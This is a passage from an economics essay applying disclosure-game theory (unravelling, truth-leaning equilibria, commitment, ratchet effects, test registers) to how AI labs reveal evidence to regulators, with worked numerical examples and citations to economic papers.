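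A lab has two ways to depart from this pattern. It can name a different pool, but labs can't fake evidence, and the claim would be false for any lab not on a boundary. Or it can send a message that no lab sends under the pattern. By the second assumption, this gets it no more than revealing everything would, and by the first assumption, its own pool gets it at least that much, so it gains nothing by departing.

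The second step deals with rules that use chance. The lab's best outcome may require, say, that half of the labs with limits near 1/2 go into pool A, where the burden is 0.1, and the other half into pool B, where it is 0.3. If labs could choose, they would all choose A, so the proof replaces the lottery with a fact about the lab. First, it adjusts the pools slightly to break the regulator's ties, and merges pools that are nearly alike until only finitely many remain. Then it cuts the range of types into thin slices and assigns whole slices to pools. Labs from 0.500 to 0.501 go to A, those from 0.501 to 0.502 go to B, and so on, alternating. The pools look almost the same to the regulator as before, so it responds in almost the same way. But a lab at 0.5015 can no longer get into A, because the statement that defines A is not true of it.

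The equilibria near the top corner are rather peculiar, because a lab might have to prove that its limit falls in one of several hundred narrow intervals on the scale, and two nearly identical labs could end up with very different burdens. With the halving bands, labs have to prove much less and still get two thirds of the maximum.

### When there are only two types

Slicing does not work when there is no range of limits to divide. Suppose a lab's limit is 2 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise. Without evidence, a burden of 1 earns the regulator 1, and a burden of 2 earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on average, so the regulator sets 2 and the lab keeps nothing.

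Information design could do better for the lab. Out of 100 labs, a disclosure scheme could pool all 40 weaker ones with 40 of the stronger ones and identify the other 20. The regulator gets 80 from the pool whether it sets a burden of 1 or 2, so it is willing to set 1. The 40 strong labs in the pool then keep 1 each, an average of 0.4 across all 100 labs.

The 20 labs that are supposed to identify themselves would get 0 by doing so, and they can instead truthfully say "my limit is 1 or 2" like every other lab. If that message had any chance of leading to a burden of 1, all 60 strong labs would send it, and the regulator would then prefer to set 2.

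The example with limits of $6 million and $10 million did not have this problem because its odds were even, so the regulator chose the lighter burden without any evidence.

Small differences between the strong labs are enough to restore the result. Suppose the 60 strong labs have limits of 2.001, 2.002 and so on up to 2.060, instead of exactly 2. The 40 weak labs and the 39 strong labs with limits up to 2.039 prove that they belong to this group. The regulator earns 79 from them with a burden of 1 and just over 78 with a burden of 2.001, so it sets 1. The other 21 labs prove that their limits lie between 2.040 and 2.060, and the regulator sets 2.040. The labs now keep 0.40 on average. A lab with a limit of 2.050 would do better in the first group but cannot truthfully claim to belong to it.

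This idea underlies Theorem 2 of the paper, which extends the result to finite lists of types as long as no single type is too likely. How much labs can gain from disclosure may therefore depend on otherwise unimportant details of the evidence.

### When an assumption fails

Ali and colleagues show that all three assumptions are necessary for the theorem by dropping each in turn. Without the first, the game can become the one that Grossman and Milgrom studied. In the earlier example, the regulator's leniency matches the safety it expects. If each extra bit of leniency is worth less to a lab than the last, then before the lab knows its test results, it would prefer a certain 1/2 to a gamble with the same average. If the value of leniency is its square root, labs would get an average value of 0.71 if they all stayed silent and 0.67 if they all disclosed fully. Information design could achieve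 the 0.71, but disclosure can't, because unravelling makes full revelation the only equilibrium outcome.

The second assumption fails if each type of lab prefers the treatment meant for the other. For example, suppose a regulator has two rulebooks and wants to apply the first to labs below 1/2 and the second to labs above. Labs below 1/2 get 0 under the first rulebook and 1/2 under the second, while labs above 1/2 get 1 under the first and 1/2 under the second, so each group prefers the other's rulebook. Whatever the regulator believes about a silent lab, and even if it chooses between the rulebooks at random, at least one group does better by staying silent. Full disclosure is therefore not an equilibrium here, although information design could easily achieve it.

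For the third assumption, suppose a model has one of four possible weaknesses. The regulator can leave the lab alone, which is worth 1 to the regulator, or restrict one feature of the model, which is worth 4 if it addresses the actual weakness and nothing otherwise. The lab gains only if it is left alone. When all four weaknesses are equally likely, a guess is worth 4 × 1/4 = 1, the same as leaving the lab alone. But if one weakness is even slightly more likely than the others, the regulator will guess. Information design can create a pool with exactly even odds, so that the regulator is willing to leave the lab alone. This can't happen in a disclosure game that starts from uneven odds. A message that rules out even one weakness makes the odds uneven. If the message that rules out nothing gave a lab some chance of being left alone, every lab would send it, and the regulator would face the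 original uneven odds.

### Which equilibrium to expect

A theory that allows almost any outcome predicts very little, so economists look for reasons to rule out some equilibria. One standard test, the intuitive criterion of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, rejects equilibria that rely on the regulator having unreasonable suspicions about unexpected messages. But the equilibria that Ali and colleagues construct pass a natural version of this test.

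In 2017, Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry proposed a different, stronger test, based on the idea that people tell the whole truth when they have nothing to gain by doing otherwise. They give the sender a tiny bonus for revealing its type completely, then shrink the bonus to zero. The equilibria that survive in the limit are called truth-leaning.

In the equilibrium where all labs stay silent, the regulator sets a burden of 1/2, and labs with limits below 1/2 shelve their models and get nothing. With even a tiny bonus for telling the truth, these labs would prove their limits, the regulator would set each burden at the limit, and they would deploy. Labs above 1/2 would stay silent as long as the bonus is smaller than their payoff from silence. The bonus can vary by type, so it can be small enough even for labs just above 1/2. The regulator would then know that a silent lab is above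 1/2, and a burden of 1/2 would still be its best response. The labs' payoff stays at 1/8, while the regulator's rises from 1/4 to 3/8.

The same reasoning works for any equilibrium in which some labs shelve their models. Truth-leaning therefore leaves only the efficient outcomes on the sloping side of the triangle. It rules out the corner that is worst for both and the outcome with no disclosure. But Ali and colleagues show that it leaves an equilibrium close to every point on that side, so it determines the total value but not how that value is divided. The regulator might earn 1/2, or barely more than the 1/4 it would have had without any evidence.

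### Negotiations, insurance and dangerous models

The burden example is essentially a pricing problem, but the theorem also covers cases without payments. One is bargaining over policy. A proposer wants the highest possible policy on some scale, but a second party with its own ideal point can veto the proposal and keep the status quo of 0. If the second party's ideal is 0.4, it will accept any policy up to 0.8, which is as far from its ideal as 0 is. If it reveals its ideal, the proposer will ask for exactly 0.8, and the second party will be no better off than under the status quo, even though both parties wanted some change.

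Disclosing a range helps here too. Suppose that ideals are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and that the proposer's payoff equals the policy. If all second parties with ideals between 1/4 and 1/2 prove only that their ideal is in that range, the best proposal is 1/2. A party at 0.4 ends up 0.1 from its ideal instead of 0.4, and a party at 0.5 gets exactly what it wants. Nobody has yet mapped the full set of achievable payoffs for this kind of bargaining, so this case has no equivalent of the triangle, but the theorem applies whatever the set is.

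In the insurance application, a customer knows how likely she is to suffer a loss, and a single insurer designs the contracts. If she reveals her risk completely, the insurer charges so much that she is no better off than without cover. Ali and colleagues relate this to the dispute over whether insurers should be allowed to use genetic tests. A customer who can say, for example, that her test result is one of several might get close to her best possible outcome. But she might also be trapped in an equilibrium where she has to reveal everything, and then a ban on disclosure would help her. Because either could happen, Ali and colleagues see a role for government agencies, intermediaries and insurers in steering people towards a good equilibrium.

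Insurance also differs from the burden example in that the customer's type affects the insurer's costs as well as her own. Kym Pram's *Disclosure, Welfare and Adverse Selection* (2021) examined how disclosure affects welfare in such markets. The January 2026 revision by Ali and colleagues adds trade with interdependent values, where what one side knows affects what the deal is worth to both. An example from the earlier text is a supplier whose quality determines both its own costs and the product's value to the buyer. *Lemonade from Lemons* (Kartik and Zhong, 2024) finds that the payoffs achievable by information design in such a trade again form a triangle, although in that paper the designer can also limit what the seller knows.

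Interdependence matters for AI because a regulator cares how dangerous a model is, and not only whether the lab will deploy it. The burden example needs just one change to include this. Let deployment do harm equal to *t*/2, so that the models worth most to their labs are also the most dangerous. The regulator now gains *a* − *t*/2 from each model deployed. Without evidence, a burden of *a* brings it

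(1 − *a*)(3*a* − 1)/4

on average, which is largest at *a* = 2/3. Two thirds of the labs shelve their models, although every one of these models is worth more than the harm it does. The regulator gets 1/12 and the labs 1/18.

Bands help both sides again, but they have to be narrower. If a lab at the bottom of a band doesn't deploy, the regulator is spared some harm, so it is more willing to lose that lab. The bottom of each band can now be no lower than two thirds of its top, so the bands run from 1 to 2/3, from 2/3 to 4/9 and so on. Every lab deploys, the regulator's payoff rises to 3/20, and the labs' rises to 1/10. Full disclosure would give the regulator 1/4 and the labs nothing.

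## Theory: when voluntary evidence can replace mandatory reporting

Ali and colleagues did not discuss AI, so applying their theorem to AI labs is an extrapolation. Most of the numerical examples of labs and regulators below extend the economists' reasoning and do not appear in their papers.

The benchmark for voluntary evidence is a perfect reporting law, under which the regulator learns everything the lab knows. Real laws fall short of this, so the comparison favors mandatory reporting.

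### Three standards

Under a strict standard, the regulator must do as well with voluntary evidence as with the perfect law in every equilibrium. Under a lenient standard, the regulator must do as well in at least one equilibrium. Under a total-surplus standard, the regulator and the lab together must do as well as they would under the perfect law, however they divide the gains.

In the burden example, with limits from 0 to 1, the regulator's payoff is 1/2 under the perfect law and between 1/4 and 1/2 under voluntary disclosure. Voluntary evidence therefore fails the strict standard, but it meets the lenient one because full disclosure is an equilibrium. It is guaranteed to meet the total-surplus standard only if labs lean towards the truth, because otherwise some may shelve models worth deploying.

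The lenient standard is little comfort to a legislature deciding whether to pass a reporting law, because it can't choose the equilibrium.

If labs have to spend money on a model before learning their limit, a perfect reporting law can leave even the regulator worse off than voluntary disclosure would. Suppose development costs 0.1. If a lab expects the regulator to see its limit and take the whole surplus, it won't develop the model, and both sides get nothing. With the halving bands, labs keep 1/6 on average, which covers the cost, and the regulator still gets 1/3. A regulator with a reporting law could avoid the problem by promising to leave labs some of the surplus, but only if the labs believed the promise.

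### Private limits and private harm

The theorem assumes that a lab never gains by revealing everything. This is plausible for evidence about how much regulation a lab could bear. For evidence about how dangerous its model is, whether the assumption holds depends on how the regulator uses what it learns.

Suppose deployment is worth 1/2 to the lab and does harm *h* to the public. Everyone knows the value of deployment, but only the lab knows *h*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A regulator that knew *h* would allow only models with a harm below 1/2. Half of all models qualify, and each brings an average net gain of 1/4, which comes to 1/8 averaged over all models. Without evidence, the expected harm is 1/2, the same as the value of deployment, so allowing every model brings no net gain on average.

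A regulator could instead charge each lab a fee equal to the harm the regulator expects from its model. If every lab stayed silent, the fee would be 1/2, which is all a model is worth to its lab. A lab with a harm of 0.2 can prove it, pay 0.2 and keep 0.3, and every other lab below 1/2 would also gain by disclosing. The labs that remain silent have an average harm of 3/4, so the fee for silence rises to 3/4 and they shelve their models. A lab with a harm of 0.6 gains nothing by proving it, because a fee of 0.6 is still more than the model is worth. Unravelling doesn't have to be complete, because the regulator doesn't need to tell these labs apart. Total surplus, which is what this regulator cares about, is 1/8 in every equilibrium, so voluntary evidence meets even the strict standard.

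By contrast, a lab has no reason to prove its safety to a regulator that takes its whole surplus. This regulator charges 1/2 for any model it allows, whatever the harm, so a lab with a harm of 0.2 keeps nothing whether it proves its safety or stays silent. If all labs stay silent, the regulator gets 0, and if a law made them report, it would get 1/8. Voluntary disclosure could produce either result or anything in between.

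AI regulators have so far been closer to the fee-setter. The fines and fees in the American state laws are too small to take a lab's surplus, and a lab with a dangerous model instead risks losing permission to deploy it. A safe lab that faces a possible ban has good reason to prove its safety. The older theory of unravelling is probably the better guide to this kind of evidence, while the theorem of Ali and colleagues is a better fit for evidence about what delays and safeguards would cost a lab.

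### A small reward for proven safety

Even the regulator that takes everything can get most of the 1/8 if it lets labs keep a little. Suppose it promises that labs that prove their harm is below 1/2 will pay 0.49 instead of 0.50. Half of all labs can prove this, and they now do so because they gain 0.01. Their average harm is 1/4, so the regulator gets 0.24 from each, or 0.12 averaged over all labs, which is 96 per cent of what the perfect law would bring. The labs don't have to prove their exact harm, and the regulator can refuse the silent ones, whose average harm is 3/4.

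The reward has to exceed the cost of showing the evidence. If redaction and expert review cost a lab 0.05, the regulator has to lower the charge to just under 0.45, and its average falls to about 0.10.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a larger reward. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify labs that opted in. Certified labs would be protected from lawsuits for damages (tort liability) when customers misused their models. Unlike a flat discount, which is worth the same to every lab that qualifies, this protection is worth most to the labs that expect the most misuse. The labs with the most dangerous models would therefore have the strongest reason to apply, and the scheme would depend on the certifiers rejecting them.

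### Whether the regulator has to bind itself

A promised reward works only if labs believe they will get it. Once a lab has proved its safety, the regulator in the example would rather charge the full 0.50. In economics, a party has commitment power if it can bind itself in advance to a response it will later want to change, as a legislature might bind an agency by statute.

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) proved in *Evidence Games* that this power has no value in one class of disclosure games. In these games, the sender always wants a higher reward, while the receiver wants the reward to match what the sender deserves. The sender can reveal all or part of its evidence, and slightly prefers to reveal all of it.

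The working-paper version of Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) illustrates this with a dean who sets a professor's salary. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value, which is 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and another quarter have evidence that they are worth only 30. Those worth 90 prove it. As in Dye's model, those with bad evidence stay silent, so the dean cannot tell them from those with none and pays both groups their average of 50. Promising a reward for bad news would not help the dean. Professors will reveal bad news only if it pays at least as well as silence, and the dean wants it to pay less, so any promise that worked would make the salaries less accurate.

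*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extended the result to several senders at once, and its explanation also applies to labs. Among silent labs, some are safer than the group's average and some are more dangerous. The safer ones would prove it if they could, so their silence means they lack proof, and no promise from the regulator can give them any. The more dangerous ones may have evidence, but the regulator wants it only to treat them more harshly. It would have to promise them better treatment to get that evidence, which would defeat the purpose. This reasoning would cover a regulator with one inspection team that must decide which of several reluctant labs to inspect.

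The result requires every type to agree on which actions are equally good, even if some types want more of what others want less of. Labs with different limits don't agree. A lab with a limit of 0.4 doesn't care whether the burden is 0.5 or 0.6, because it would shelve its model either way, but a lab with a limit of 0.7 does. Commitment can therefore help the regulator in the burden example. Suppose the regulator commits to a burden of 99 per cent of the limit for any lab that proves its exact limit, and a burden of 1 for any other lab. Every lab then proves its limit, and the regulator gets 0.495, whereas without commitment it might get only 1/4. Voluntary evidence nearly meets the strict standard here, but only because a silent lab can't deploy, which makes the scheme a reporting requirement in practice.

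In the harm example, when the regulator takes the whole surplus, labs are indifferent between showing their evidence and withholding it. If they show it anyway, the regulator gets its 1/8 without promising anything. If showing it takes even a little effort, no lab will do so, and the regulator gets 0 unless it can commit to rewarding disclosure. Since evidence about AI models does take effort to prepare and redact, the regulator should plan for the less favourable case.

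Hart and colleagues also give an example in which commitment helps because the sender does not always want more. A professor is equally likely to be worth 60 and have no evidence, or to be worth 30 and have evidence that proves it. Those worth 30 want a salary close to 50, since a higher one would bring duties they dislike. Without commitment, they stay silent and the dean pays everyone 45. If the dean could commit to paying 30 for bad evidence and 70 for silence, both salaries would be equally far from 50, so these professors would tell the truth. The dean's average squared error would fall from 225 to 50. Similarly, a lab that feared lawsuits might prefer moderate restrictions on a dangerous model to none, and a regulator that could commit might get it to disclose.

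Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, shows that the finding that commitment is worthless no longer holds once evidence can be wrong, as safety test results can be. In a later experiment, *Evidence Games*, Osun and Ozbay found that commitment changed outcomes even where the theory predicts it should not, raising senders' rewards and helping receivers judge them more accurately. They attribute this to people who dislike lying and share bad evidence even when it lowers their reward, which a receiver who can commit can exploit. Companies may not share that dislike of lying.

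### When the rules tighten after each disclosure

Most labs expect to release more than one model, so they have to consider how the regulator will use today's evidence to set later rules. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, modelled a similar problem in centrally planned economies. The ratchet effect arose because planners revised a firm's incentives based on its past performance, so managers held back production to avoid more demanding terms later. Freixas and colleagues assumed that the planner could not commit to a procedure for revising the terms, an assumption they thought more realistic than those of earlier models.

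In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied a regulator that pays a firm according to its observed costs over two periods and revises the terms between them. The firm knows how efficient it is, but the regulator does not. When efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period terms can lead every type of firm to reveal its efficiency. A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one loses almost nothing in the first period, because a tiny change from its best level of effort hardly affects its payoff. In the second period, it gets terms meant for the less efficient firm and makes a non-negligible profit.

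The lab in the opening example, whose limit is either $6 million or $10 million, would face this choice. If its limit is $10 million, silence is worth $4 million per model. If the regulator wanted the lab's cost records badly enough, it might offer a burden of $5 million in exchange for proof of the higher limit. A lab with one model to release would accept and keep $5 million. A lab with two models would stay silent and keep $8 million, because disclosure would leave it $5 million on the first model and nothing on the second, once the regulator was free to use the proof. If a statute fixed the burden at $5 million for both models, the lab would disclose and keep $10 million.

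Laffont and Tirole likewise find that a regulator that can bind itself should offer the same terms in both periods and commit not to use in the second what it learned in the first. They doubt that regulators can do this, since one administration cannot bind the next. But a weaker promise may be enough. They cite work by David Baron and David Besanko in which a regulator that only has to treat the firm "fairly" in the second period can get the firm to reveal its efficiency in the first.

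Vague evidence also protects a lab when the regulator resets the rules. With the halving bands, a lab that proves its limit is between 1/2 and 1 faces a burden of 1/2. When the regulator sets the burden for the lab's next model, 1/2 is still its best choice, because it has learned nothing more about the lab. A lab that proved its exact limit would not have this protection. Labs that expect frequent rule changes therefore have a reason to report only a model's broad category and withhold the underlying numbers.

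### Menus of terms

A regulator can also learn about labs by offering several sets of terms and seeing which one each lab chooses. The classic model is Baron and Myerson (1982). As *Inequality-Aware Regulation* (Mäkimattila, 2026) describes it, the regulator weighs efficiency against the profits it has to leave to firms so that they will reveal their costs. Mäkimattila finds the same tension in setting quality standards, where a higher standard means either leaving more profit to low-cost firms or accepting a greater risk that high-cost firms shut down.

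A menu works only if different labs want different items on it. In the burden example, every lab would choose the lightest burden, so the regulator can't do better than setting a single burden of 1/2 and earning 1/4. Adding delays or random refusals to the menu doesn't raise that figure, but evidence can.

Menus work better for harm because a regulator can make labs pay for it afterwards. If each lab has to pay for all the harm its model does, labs whose harm is below 1/2 deploy and the rest don't. Total surplus reaches 1/8 without any lab showing the regulator evidence.

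The economist Roland Fryer proposed a menu of regulatory options for AI that relies partly on such payments. *The Economics of Regulating AI* (Fryer, 2026) argues that a regulator often can't observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that developers take advantage of this. A summary of the article, *WSJ Opinion*, describes two tracks. On track A, a lab gets lighter compliance in return for full transparency to a certified auditor, which is easy for a safe lab but ruinous for one that is hiding something. On track B, the lab owes no transparency but is strictly liable, with penalties that match the social cost. The idea is that safe labs will choose A and risky labs will choose B.

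The two tracks may not separate safe labs from risky ones so cleanly. Suppose track A costs a lab 0.1, and the auditor fails any model with a harm above 0.3. A lab with a harm of 0.2 chooses A, and a lab with a harm of 0.4 chooses B. But a lab with a harm of 0.05 also chooses B, because it expects to pay only 0.05 there. Track B would then attract the safest labs along with the risky ones. To prevent this, the regulator would have to make track A extremely cheap or charge labs something for choosing track B even when no harm occurs. Only track B works without an auditor seeing the lab's evidence.

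Liability stops working if labs can't pay for all the harm they cause. If the most a lab could pay were 0.4, every lab would deploy, because each would keep at least 0.1 after paying. The gain of 1/8 would disappear, and the public would bear an average of 0.18 in uncompensated harm.

Labs may also be wrong about their own models. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that taxes on harm fail when developers and the regulator disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers believe. In the harm example, a lab that expected only half the true harm would deploy a model with a harm of 0.8, because it would expect to owe 0.4. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval in two stages. The regulator either permits full release at once or first requires a trial with a set number of users and decides from the results whether to permit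 full release. In their model everyone sees what the trial reveals, so the developer has nothing to withhold, which makes the scheme closer to mandatory reporting than to a menu.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, designed a menu of licences based on tests whose outcomes the regulator observes itself. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence, which caps the price it may charge according to how its model performs. Suppose the fee is 1 and a licence allows earnings of 1.25 if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A provider whose model passes with probability *p* expects to earn 1.25*p*, which exceeds the fee only if *p* is above 0.8. A provider that knows its model's chance is lower won't pay the fee, even though the model might pass by luck.

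Singh and colleagues prove that a menu of this kind can keep out all non-compliant providers, and no compliant ones, only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. (The set of non-compliant results must also include its boundary.) Checklists often break this condition. For example, a rule might require a model to behave safely in more than 80 per cent of cyber tests and of biology tests. If one model scores 100 and 70 per cent and another scores 70 and 100, neither complies, but a provider that sends each query to one of them at random scores 85 on both. Under any licence, that provider's expected earnings are the average of what the two models would earn separately, so a licence that makes entry worthwhile for the mixture also makes it worthwhile for at least one of the non-compliant models. The regulator can keep them all out only by also excluding some providers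 that comply. This is a serious limitation because rules for frontier models usually cover several dangers.

### One rule for every lab

Ali and colleagues let the receiver tailor its response to each sender, but statutes generally apply the same terms to all labs of a certain kind. Fryer notes that New York's RAISE Act gives developers of frontier systems 72 hours to report safety incidents. That deadline doesn't depend on what each developer has shown about itself.

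Suppose there were very many labs, with limits spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the regulator set a single burden for all of them. The regulator would already know the spread, so it would set the burden at 1/2 and earn 1/4 per lab. Evidence about any one lab would not change that burden, whether the evidence was voluntary or mandatory, so voluntary evidence would match mandatory reporting by all three standards.

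But there are few frontier labs, so one lab's evidence can affect the rule for everyone. With two labs and a perfect reporting law, the regulator would set the common burden at whichever of the two labs' limits gave it the higher payoff. Its payoff would average 5/12 per lab, compared with 1/4 without evidence.

A common burden also changes the labs' incentives. Suppose everyone knows that lab A has a limit of 0.1, while lab B's limit could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If B stays silent, the regulator does best to set a burden of 0.5, which A can't bear but which earns 0.25 on average. A burden of 0.1 would earn only 0.19. If B proves that its limit is 0.15, a burden of 0.1 on both labs earns 0.2, while a burden of 0.15 on B alone earns 0.15, so the regulator chooses 0.1 and B keeps 0.05. B gains by revealing its exact limit, which the theorem's first assumption rules out. If its limit had been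 0.9, B would have stayed silent and kept 0.4. A common burden therefore gives labs with low limits more reason to disclose, but labs with high limits still have reason to stay silent.

A uniform rule can work as well as tailored ones. In Mäkimattila's model, when the regulator cares strongly about consumers who can pay little, it can do best by requiring the firm to offer one affordable basic option and letting it design everything above that.

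For evidence about harm, a threshold fixed in statute also has the advantage of binding the regulator. If the law lets any lab that proves a harm below 1/2 deploy at a charge of 0.49, the regulator can't take back the last 0.01 after seeing the proof. Legislators have to choose the threshold without knowing exactly where it should be, but a moderate mistake loses fairly little surplus. A threshold of 0.3 or 0.7 would still give a total surplus of 0.105 out of a possible 0.125.

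Legislators may lack the information they need to revise the threshold. Labs need only prove that they pass the current one, so a lab with a harm of 0.05 and a lab with a harm of 0.45 can submit the same evidence. The legislature may then know that half of all models qualify, but not how many would meet a stricter rule, and the labs that could provide this information have good reason to withhold it.

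## Theory: which tests are run and which results are shown

The models so far assume that the lab already knows how dangerous its AI system is. A real lab has to find out by running tests, and tests can mislead. The lab decides which tests to run, when to stop and which results to show, and the reporting rules affect all three decisions. Rivals and legislators also read what it publishes.

### Three passes out of how many?

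Suppose that a safe model passes any given test with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.5, and that the regulator starts out thinking the two equally likely. A lab reports three tests, all passed. If it ran only those three, a safe model had a 0.9³ = 0.729 chance of this record and a dangerous one a 0.5³ = 0.125 chance. The regulator should then believe that the model is safe with probability

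0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) = 0.85.

Now suppose the lab ran ten tests and picked three passes to show. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least three tests out of ten. A dangerous one passes at least three with probability 0.945, so the regulator should put the chance that the model is safe at 1 / (1 + 0.945), or 0.51. The regulator learns almost nothing from the three passes, although every log is genuine. If the other seven results were all failures, the chance of safety given the full record would be below one in ten thousand.

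A regulator that knew the lab had run ten tests could treat every missing result as a failure, and unravelling would lead the lab to disclose the rest. Selection works because the regulator doesn't know how many results exist, much as it doesn't know in Dye's model whether the lab has any. This also hurts honest labs. Suppose reports have room for three results, and the regulator thinks it equally likely that a lab ran three tests or ten. Three passes should then raise its belief only to 0.62, whereas they should raise it to 0.85 if it knew the lab had run only three tests.

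Labs can select among models too. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) notes that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, luck alone would still put the best score about two standard deviations above the average.

When the evidence is about how much regulation a lab could bear, the lab selects in the other direction. It would show the regulator the three highest of ten internal estimates of what a delay would cost, so that the regulator sets a lighter burden.

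Selection sometimes makes evidence more informative. Suppose a dangerous model never passes a very hard test and a safe model passes it half the time. If a lab runs the test once, a safe model has a 1 in 2 chance of showing a pass. If the lab does ten independent runs and reports the best result, the chance rises to 1,023 in 1,024, and a pass still rules out a dangerous model. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) cites work by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen on when a selected sample is more informative than a random one. A regulator worried about selection should therefore prefer tests that a dangerous model can't pass by luck.

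### A quota or a register

A law that required each lab to report three results would not help in the example, because the lab that ran ten tests could still choose which three to report. Raising the quota to ten would only make labs run more tests in private. A dangerous model would need 20 tests on average to get ten passes, and a safe one would need about 11. Since labs can automate many tests, running the extra nine might take very little work. Even a law that named the tests would not be enough if a lab could rerun a failed test with slightly different settings, because a dangerous model would need only two attempts per pass on average.

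With a register, the lab has to record each test before running it, so the regulator knows how many results to expect. If ten tests are registered, a safe model passes nine on average and a dangerous one passes five. The chance that the model is safe is 0.98 after nine passes and one failure, and below 0.01 after five of each. The law doesn't have to make the lab publish the results, because the regulator can count a registered test with no result as a failure. Herresthal reports that in a 2009 model of medical trials by Dahm, González and Porteiro, a compulsory register combined with voluntary publication of results brings full transparency. But in that model the register also led firms to invest less in research.

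Enforcing registration would be harder for AI than for medicine. A drug trial needs patients and doctors, who would notice if it never appeared on the register. An AI lab can run a test overnight on its own computers, look at the result and then decide whether to register the test as if it had not yet been run. An AI register would probably need inspectors with access to the labs' computing logs.

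### Whether labs look at all

As in the earlier example, safety is evenly spread from 0 to 1 and the regulator's leniency equals the safety it expects. But now a lab learns its model's safety only if it pays 0.05 for a test.

Under mandatory disclosure, a lab can skip the test and say so. The regulator believes it, because the law would punish the lab for hiding a result, and grants 1/2. A lab that tests has to report whatever it finds, so it also gets 1/2 on average, but it has paid 0.05 for the test. So labs don't test, and the regulator learns nothing.

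Under voluntary disclosure, if the regulator expects no lab to test, it grants 1/2 to silent labs. A lab could then test, publish any result above 1/2 and withhold the rest. This would bring it 5/8 on average, a gain of 1/8 that exceeds the 0.05 cost of testing, so labs start testing. Once they all test, unravelling drives the rating for silence down to 0. A lab that skipped the test can't prove that it has no result to withhold, so it has to test as well. Every lab therefore tests and discloses, and each is left with 0.45 on average, less than it would have had under the mandate.

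Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, modeled sellers and consumers and found that, paradoxically, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, studied a sender who can run a series of tests and report them selectively. If the receiver can't see how much research the sender has done, the sender does more of it, discloses everything and ends up worse off. The extra research can benefit society, so a disclosure mandate can do harm. Henry also found cases where the sender withholds evidence, which strengthen the argument for a mandate.

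The paradox depends on outsiders not knowing who has tested. If the regulator could see that a lab had not run the test, it would have no reason to suspect that lab of hiding a bad result. The lab would keep its 1/2 under either rule and would not bother to test.

It also depends on the lab having no use for the results. In the previous section's fee example, the regulator charges each lab the harm it expects from the model, and the model is worth 1/2 to the lab. A lab that doesn't test pays 1/2 and keeps nothing. A lab that tests can choose to deploy only when the harm is below 1/2, and it keeps 1/8 on average. Whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary, the lab will therefore pay up to 1/8 for a test, which is also what the test is worth to society.

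### Which rule wins

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010) models firms whose testing costs differ. Some firms find testing too expensive, so under voluntary disclosure, as in Dye's model, firms with bad results can stay silent and look like firms that didn't test. But more firms test than under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that tests can withhold bad results, and consumers will suspect a firm that doesn't test of withholding them anyway. Either rule can be better for society. The two are equivalent only under strict liability, where firms pay for all the harm they cause, because consumers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk.

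Polinsky and Shavell could not find a neat general condition for when each rule wins, but a rough one is easy to state. Suppose that good and bad results are equally likely, and that the regulator's knowing about them is worth *G* and *B* to society. A share *m* of labs would test under mandatory disclosure, and a larger share *v* under voluntary disclosure, when they would hide the bad results. Ignoring the cost of the extra tests and the unfair suspicion of untested labs, voluntary disclosure wins if

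*vG* > *m*(*G* + *B*).

If a bad result is worth four times as much as a good one, labs would have to be more than five times as likely to test under the voluntary rule as under the mandate. That is impossible if at least a fifth of them would test under the mandate.

For frontier AI, the condition seems to favour mandatory disclosure. A bad result could allow the regulator to prevent a catastrophe, so *B* is probably much larger than *G*. Labs also have commercial reasons to measure what their models can do, which keeps *m* high. The argument for voluntary disclosure is stronger for tests of no commercial interest, such as a search for a rare failure that no customer has noticed. A lab might well skip such a search if it had to report the results.

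A regulator could require tests as well as disclosure, but only tests it knows how to specify, which is an obstacle for risks such as loss of control. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly regulate testing, but they note that testing rules are limited in practice. American bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

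Labs also choose how much a test can reveal. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose their own tests, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. Raising the standard for a pass can make the market better informed and reduce spending on tests.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that tougher enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information, so it is not always better.

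### When the lab shares some of the regulator's concern

A register can discourage testing even if tests are free. In Herresthal's model, a company and a regulator both want unsafe products off the market, but the regulator demands stronger evidence of safety.

Suppose that 60 of 100 deployed models are safe. The regulator wants to withdraw any model that is less than 60 per cent likely to be safe. The lab's threshold is 20 per cent, because it considers losing a safe model four times as bad as keeping a dangerous one. A further test would prove 42 models safe and 16 dangerous. It would be inconclusive for the other 42, of which 18 are safe. An inconclusive result therefore lowers the chance of safety to 43 per cent, which is too low for the regulator but high enough for the lab.

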